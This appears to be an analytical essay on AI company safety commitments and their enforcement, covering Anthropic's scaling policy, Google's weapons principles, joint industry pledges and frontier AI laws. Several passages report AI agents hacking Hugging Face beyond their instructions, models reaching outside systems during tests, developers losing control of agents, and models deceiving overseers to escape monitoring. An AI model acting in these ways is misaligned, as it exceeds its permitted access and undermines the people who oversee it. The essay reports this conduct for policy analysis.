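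Honesty is a good reason for a company to tell the public that a promise has become unrealistic, but a weaker reason to let the company decide this alone. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and required an independent body to approve any exception. Instead, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the directors. Anthropic must publish a new version by the date it takes effect, so the public may learn of a change only on that day. Williams and Freund suggest other promises Anthropic could have added with fairly little burden, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

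Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking trust. Some say employees repeatedly told them that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to abandon its commitments, and that people made career decisions on that understanding. Karnofsky has accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression, but says he always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. The escape clause partly supports him. But according to Anthropic's own change log, the 2024 version kept the company's promise not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, so it is hard to blame readers for believing it.

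The policy failed to bind Anthropic for the simpler reason that the company's board could always amend it, which was clear from the start. The promise could make a breach embarrassing, and it evidently encouraged the company to prepare, but it could not stop managers who had sincerely changed their minds.

### A threshold reached without a pause

Version 3.4 has been in force since July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in a December 2 update to its policy page.

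In November, Anthropic determined that it had met this policy's threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the announcement to a November 10 amendment to the company's share prospectus. The threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that AI models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which does not seem close. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, for reasons that plausibly include automation, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before.

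Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR, which had reviewed the unredacted August Risk Report, calculated from Anthropic's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

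Once crossing the threshold no longer risked triggering a pause, Anthropic declared that it had crossed it, based on a forecast rather than proof. This gives Karnofsky's argument some support. But the company also had a legal reason to be frank, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. And since the declaration now disrupts the company less, it may alarm governments less than a pause would have.

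The declaration calls for the security research, record-keeping and testing set out in Anthropic's own plans. It also requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits important information. But the policy did not require Anthropic to stop developing more capable models, except perhaps through the promise about having a clear lead.

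### Amodei's call to slow down

By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

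Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps. The first, and the only one Anthropic committed itself to, was to place outside evaluators inside each company. The second was common limits among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

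According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated on November 5 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Because the estimate is a year-on-year comparison, it is little evidence of whether the September essay, then less than two months old, had changed anything. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's October share filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic would accept evaluators but would not slow down in other ways unless the whole industry did.

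By November 30, Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable.

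Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted to guard its model weights better and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

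### How much time the delay buys

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can probably begin the training run with better methods than it had in November.

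The forecasters expect more from the waiting period, provided Anthropic maintains it for as long as rapid progress lasts. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the forecasters' model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, so its results are not independent evidence.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
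| Pretraining six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait, which Amodei proposes for all companies | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

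None of these comes near the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the only safe course was to stop. After reading the new figures, Häggström revised the comparison so that the driver slows only to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

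The forecasts estimate how long the delay postpones dangerous AI, not how much safer the next model will be. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the model, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days of progress. Outsiders can't yet judge this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished training some models and planned to use the time and computing power to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. That offers some protection, but the OpenAI dismissals suggest that the employee may risk being fired.

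The delay shows that a company can hold back without a rule requiring it to. As far as Anthropic has said, its scaling policy did not require the delay. Since version 3.1, the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it sees fit. But a voluntary delay gives rivals and the public less assurance than a promise does, because they can't count on the company to delay again.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that such examples will spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best if Anthropic leads the industry, which also speeds the industry up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this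 is a bad trade because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence in return for safety standards he considers still far too low.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the September essay on different grounds. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but argues that the head of an AI company should not decide how fast the industry moves. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf argues that its proposals all benefit the company and that it could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that such monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines.

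Karpf wrote two months before the training delay. The delay put Anthropic at some disadvantage, which weakens the charge that its proposals all serve its own interests. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself also fits the later essay less well. As Lifland quotes it, that essay says the government should be able to block the training and release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Such a law would also apply to Anthropic.

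The delay nonetheless illustrates Karpf's main point. Amodei's company decided that its security was not good enough, chose six weeks as the minimum, and will decide in January whether the work is done. If it gets that wrong, much of the harm will fall on people who had no say in these decisions. Amodei responds that he would stop altogether if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But few people outside the company could tell whether the evidence had reached that point, and a chief executive with shares to sell is badly placed to judge.

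### Google's promise on weapons

Google made a simpler promise in 2018, more because of its employees than its managers. In 2017 it had begun work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video. When staff found out, several thousand signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. In early June 2018, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

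A few days later, Pichai published a set of AI principles that included a list of applications Google would not pursue. The list included weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai said Google would continue to help armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Google had already decided to leave Maven when it made the promise, so the promise did not cause that decision. It probably influenced a larger one in October 2018, when Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The company said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also said that parts of the contract required government certifications it lacked, so the principles may have led it to give up a contract it was unlikely to win. Other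 contractors carried on with Maven, so the principles did not stop the military from getting what it wanted.

The promise also gave staff a standard to cite when they objected to later contracts, but that standard had wide gaps. A promise not to build weapons does not rule out selling cloud computing to an army. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, and in 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Employees protested against the Israeli contract with sit-ins at Google offices in April 2024. Google, which had changed its policy in response to a protest in 2018, dismissed about 50 people.

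Google removed the list of forbidden applications in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. They also wrote that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. The new principles still refer to human oversight, international law and human rights, but they don't rule out weapons.

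These arguments for helping democratic governments defend themselves persuade many people. They do not fully explain why Google had to drop the weapons clause, because the old principles already allowed a good deal of military work. Google could have kept the clause and defined "weapon" more narrowly. The promise had also become less attractive because OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all opened their models to American defence work by the end of 2024, and Google would have been turning down business its rivals could accept.

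Google's weapons clause lasted nearly seven years, compared with about two and a half for Anthropic's pause commitment. One likely reason is that Google could refuse weapons work and still sell advertising, cloud services and AI to almost everyone else, whereas a pause would have held back Anthropic's main product. Google's rule was also easier to apply in obvious cases, because a missile guidance system is easier to recognise than a model that has crossed a capability threshold.

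Google and Anthropic could drop their promises without anyone else's agreement, unlike Schelling's house buyer, who made his bet with a third party. The employees who had pressed for Google's promise could protest again or leave, and Anthropic's critics could say they had lost trust in it, but they had no right to enforce the original promises.

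## Pledges that several AI companies make together

Anthropic said it could not commit to the strictest safeguards alone while its competitors did less. A joint pledge should ease this problem, because every company that signs accepts the same limits. Signing together may be enough in a Stag Hunt, where each company would keep to the limits if it trusted the others to do the same. If each would gain by breaking the limits whatever the others did, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the companies also need a penalty, and the main joint pledges on AI safety don't include one.

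### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Others joined later. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the companies also agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and limitations, and to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and other outsiders helped to assess the risks. A company could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but it would then share the details with its own government.

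This let the companies decide for themselves which information was too sensitive to publish. The phrase "if at all" also allowed a company to use no outside testers, as long as it said so.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet. The release did not include a model card, the document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model. On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June.

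That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter. The lawmakers objected to the delay, to how little the card contained about outside evaluations, and to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google said that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that the institute and other outside testers checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

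The case against Google on timing is weaker than the letter suggests. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for a report, and Google called the March version a preview and said it would publish a fuller report when it made the final version generally available. The lawmakers seem to have noticed this gap, because they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model and to publish its safety reports on a set timeline. Their definition is better because a preview that anyone can use is about as risky as a finished product.

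Google's position on outside testing is harder to defend. It had promised to explain what role outsiders play, but it did not answer when Fortune asked in April whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. Its August statement named the British institute but none of the other testers.

Anyone could see that Google had released the model without publishing the report, and journalists were asking about it within days, so detection was not the main problem. In the two-company game, a modest penalty is enough to deter a breach that outsiders are certain to notice. Google faced criticism but no fine, and apparently preferred the criticism to delaying the launch.

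Signing with other companies may have made the criticism easier to bear. Critics were also complaining that Meta's safety report on Llama 4 was too brief, and OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". When several signatories fall short in the same few months, each looks fairly normal, and none is in a good position to criticize the others.

Google had made similar promises at the White House in July 2023 and under a G7 code of conduct that October, so in Seoul it agreed to report on its models for at least the third time. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that lawmakers would need to write transparency requirements "that the companies can't shirk".

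### The White House accord of September 2026

The next big joint pledge came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed security failures in which their models reached outside systems during tests. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the company signatories as Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic).

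Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the accord is not specifically about machines that surpass humans.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the four layers of control that each company should have:

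- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that keep the model from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
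- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with what they find.

These are sensible measures, and the board committee addresses a weakness that SaferAI's graders found in most safety frameworks. But an internal team helps only if managers listen to it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in (cited in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord would have given those staff a board committee to report to, which might have made a difference if the committee had been willing to delay a launch.

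Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. That may be true, but it fits poorly with an agreement whose signatories are supposed to hire outside auditors.

Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, made the fullest criticism of the wording. The law requires that committee's agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin points out that the six companies wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. He argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could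 show that a company had broken such a statement. The signatories did use "will" when they promised to meet regularly and set standards. Martin also considers the accord less detailed than the 2023 White House commitments, on which the companies scored only about half on average.

Martin's reading may be slightly too strict. According to Mascellino, the signatories mention in the accord that laws or regulations might one day make sense, but they commit to the measures regardless. A reader could fairly take that as a promise, though it has no date or penalty, and the accord created no new regulatory requirements.

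The promise to meet could matter because antitrust law can hinder companies from agreeing on common limits, as it did in the chemical industry. Amodei had asked the government to waive those restrictions for safety work, and Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal officials would not enforce them. A signal is less reassuring than a change in the law, however, because a later administration could disagree and private parties can also bring antitrust cases.

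The accord does not require any company to slow down. A company acting alone could adopt each of the four layers without falling far behind, so the companies hardly needed a joint pledge to do it. A joint pledge would be more useful for larger sacrifices, such as a long delay before training a more powerful model, but the signatories were least likely to agree on those. Amodei had called for slower progress, whereas Huang said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", so a text that both men could sign was bound to avoid the question of pace.

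Martin objects mainly that the accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. In his view, moving staff, money and computing power to safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on making models more capable. He mentions that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 while its revenue grew more than tenfold. A company in that position has strong reasons to keep releasing better models, whatever its chief executive believes about the risks.

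### The deadlines that followed in December

The administration set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI risks and government oversight, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* (2026). In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

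On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord's measures. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from the White House's statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance. The December announcement lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI.

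The deadlines do not seem to be binding, although news reports disagree. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding and cites Semafor, the news site that broke the story. But the Semafor passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes "official deadlines" within a "nonbinding accord". LaCasse also writes that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing a deadline.

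The two accounts also differ, though less, on how firm the promises are. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, applies the words "will aim" to all the measures, while Stan's breakdown applies them only to the board meeting. Stan's account is more detailed. Neither account mentions a penalty.

The deadlines are still an improvement, because journalists will be able to ask each company in January for its auditor's name. Without deadlines, as in September, a company could have said for years that it believed it should have an auditor. The deadlines also fit Schelling's advice that parties who don't trust each other should take small steps, because each company can see whether its rivals have hired auditors before its own January deadlines arrive.

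The companies have to show little by those dates, though. There is no deadline for completing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. According to Faisal, the companies also have no deadline for putting all the safeguards into practice, and nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may also be reluctant to criticise it.

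Faisal also reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association. This is convenient for passing on technical advice, but the history of Responsible Care suggests it would be a poor way to handle a complaint against a signatory, because an association depends on the companies it would have to criticise.

### The Dumfries House Principles

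The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises private discussions of international affairs, published ten principles for AI the day after the White House meeting. King Charles III had brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the foundation ran the confidential talks that followed.

The principles are very general. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and people must always control it because the "stakes are ultimate". Developers must address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", and AI should expand opportunities for "fulfilling work that contributes to human dignity". The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) also lists "prudence at the frontier", human accountability,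 care for the environment and fair sharing of benefits and burdens.

It is not clear that any company signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the "signatories". The Ditchley Foundation's announcement instead describes people from these companies and Amazon as participants who contributed to the principles, and does not mention a signature. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News says only that representatives of four companies were "on hand" for the publication.

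The foundation's description is probably more accurate, since the foundation ran the talks and published the result. George Osborne of OpenAI said that "we welcome" the principles, which suggests that someone else issued them. Companies may well have agreed to the text, and some may have signed a copy, but the safest description is that they helped to write it and publicly supported it.

The difference would matter more if the principles contained something a signatory could clearly break. "Prudence at the frontier" does not specify when a company should stop training a model, and the foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. It hopes to give people values and limits for judging their choices. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers would have to put them into practice, for instance by making clear who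 is accountable for an AI system at each stage of its life.

### Differences between the three pledges

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Definite tasks, such as publishing a framework, but each company sets its own risk thresholds | Four layers of control, with dates since December | General values |
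| Coverage | 20 companies from several countries, after later additions | Six American companies | Contributors from several large companies, with signatures in doubt |
| Checking | Outsiders read what companies publish | An auditor whom each company hires, and a committee of its own board | No inspector |
| Consequence of a breach | Criticism | Criticism, and possibly displeasure at the White House | Criticism, if anyone can identify a breach |

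The Joint Commitment is the only one of the three that calls for each company to have an outside auditor, but it covers far fewer companies than the Seoul commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in Seoul but not at the White House in 2026, where no Chinese developer signed either. The Chinese company Zhipu AI was among the original Seoul signatories, but DeepSeek was not. The Ditchley Foundation names no Chinese developer among the companies that contributed to the Dumfries House Principles.

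A company's absence weakens a pledge most when keeping the promise would put the signatories at a competitive disadvantage. Google can hire an external auditor without losing many customers, even if DeepSeek has none. But if the six signatories agreed to delay their next models by a year, companies outside the agreement would have a year to catch up. So the current membership may be enough for pledges on audits and board committees, but it would probably be too small for an agreement to slow down.

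### Arguments for signing anyway

Supporters of joint pledges can point out that the alternative is often nothing. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse when six companies and a president agreed on the one-page accord. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". Signing was quick, but the companies took another two months to agree on dates, and some of the most important ones are still missing.

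Flexibility is another advantage. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model, and companies can change a voluntary standard as soon as a better method appears. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but warns that other questions remain unanswered. Critics can reply that the companies could use the same flexibility to weaken the standard, as several have already done with their own safety frameworks. Weakening a shared standard might be even easier, because no single company would stand out for retreating.

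Zuckerberg defended the accord as a way to give the public and customers confidence that AI works as its makers intend. He called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026), and Amodei also called it "a start". By contrast, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord could delay a law even though several signatories expected more to follow.

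The strongest argument for joint pledges is that outsiders can quote them later. The 60 lawmakers could hold Google to the promise it had made in Seoul instead of arguing from first principles that safety reports are a good idea. Google felt obliged to answer, and its answer included the information about the AI Security Institute that it had not given in April. The gain was real but small, given that the letter came five months after the model.

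Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks such gains are too small to matter. Duball quotes him as saying that the risks will fall only with "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" that push developers into unsafe decisions. The Gemini dispute partly supports him, since Google did not publish the report on time despite its promise. But legislators also need to know what to require, and they can learn which parts of a pledge are practical from companies' attempts to follow it.

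The task force could also strengthen the current accord without waiting for Congress. On January 1, it could publish a list of the companies that have hired an auditor, with each auditor's name and the date by which the first audit will be complete. The list would not hurt those companies, but it would let customers and investors see which of their rivals had not hired an auditor, and those rivals would have to explain why.

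## Laws that make company commitments enforceable

The White House accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. But a company that falsely told customers it had hired an auditor could still be taken to court, because American law already punishes businesses for deceiving people. Legislators can also go further by requiring companies to publish and follow their own safety rules or by writing the rules themselves.

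### Treating a broken promise as deception

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has long used the ban on deceptive practices against companies that break their own privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of misleading users about who could see their data. Facebook settled, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement.

Deception law is harder to apply to safety promises. "Safety comes first" is too vague to be false. A promise about next year's model was not a lie if the company meant it at the time, so Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment would be difficult to challenge as deception. A company can also avoid the risk of a deception claim by saying nothing about safety.

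The most important test so far began in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's Office says in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has not yet answered these allegations in court.

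Unlike a journalist, an attorney general can subpoena documents. But Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A judge can now order the company to produce more.

The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It does not cite SB 53, the state's AI safety law, although an unfair competition claim can rest on breaches of other statutes. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's promises. If a court agrees that the company's testing endangers the public, it can order OpenAI to remove the danger.

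Unfair competition penalties are at most $2,500 per violation, but a court can find many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants.

The Florida Attorney General's Office has sued OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive practices and wants the court to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Personal liability could matter more than the size of any fine, since a fine on the company falls mainly on its shareholders.

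### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to have a safety framework and follow it. A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover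 ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, protection of model weights, and risks from models that only the company's staff use.

The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the day it deploys a new model. Deploying means making the model available for others to use, except when the main purpose is development or evaluation. A public preview would probably count, which would remove the excuse Google had when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report in 2025.

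SB 53 also turned arguments about what a company's framework means into legal questions. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards. According to Fortune, OpenAI had used the safety report released with the model to try to clarify the disputed wording. The law excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so a judge could decide what OpenAI's words required. But only the Attorney General can bring the case.

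SB 53's reporting requirement has gaps. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury or leads to a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. KQED reports that the Hugging Face attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Unless the attack met the conditions for deception, OpenAI may have had no duty under the law to report it.

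Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the section on penalties names only large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue could train a very powerful model and face no fine under that section.

The reports are confidential. From January 2027, the state will publish an annual summary with anonymised, combined figures. This will help legislators see whether incidents are becoming more common, but researchers won't be able to compare companies the way they compared chemical plants.

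### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) rewrote the original act, and most of its text closely follows SB 53. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. They must also register with and pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules.

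Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act were stricter. A first violation could originally have cost a company up to $10 million, and each later one up to $30 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that legislators also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections.

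The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year, and skipping the audit is itself a violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit and framework requirements begin in January 2028, a year after the registration and whistleblower rules. The law firm thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard. This seems right, because companies are unlikely to write separate, laxer frameworks for other states.

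### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has put more of the standard into the law itself. Its AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act sets no minimum revenue and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

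The duties are broad, so the EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to fill in the details. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must still show that it complies in some other way. Signatories promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model before release. They also agree to deadlines for first reporting a serious incident, which range from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if it injures no one, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would be more likely to count as a reportable incident than under SB 53.

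The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, order safeguards, and restrict or recall the model. It has had these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how firmly it will use them.

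| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
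| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models | Same, plus registration | Same, plus registration and an annual audit | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
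| Whistleblowers | Protected, with limits | No provision in the Act | Protected, with limits | Protected under a separate EU directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a state office for registration | Attorney General, with a state agency for registration | European Commission |

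### Employees who report a danger

Only employees can see much of what these laws forbid. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing certain staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who complained monthly updates, and share the complaints with directors every quarter.

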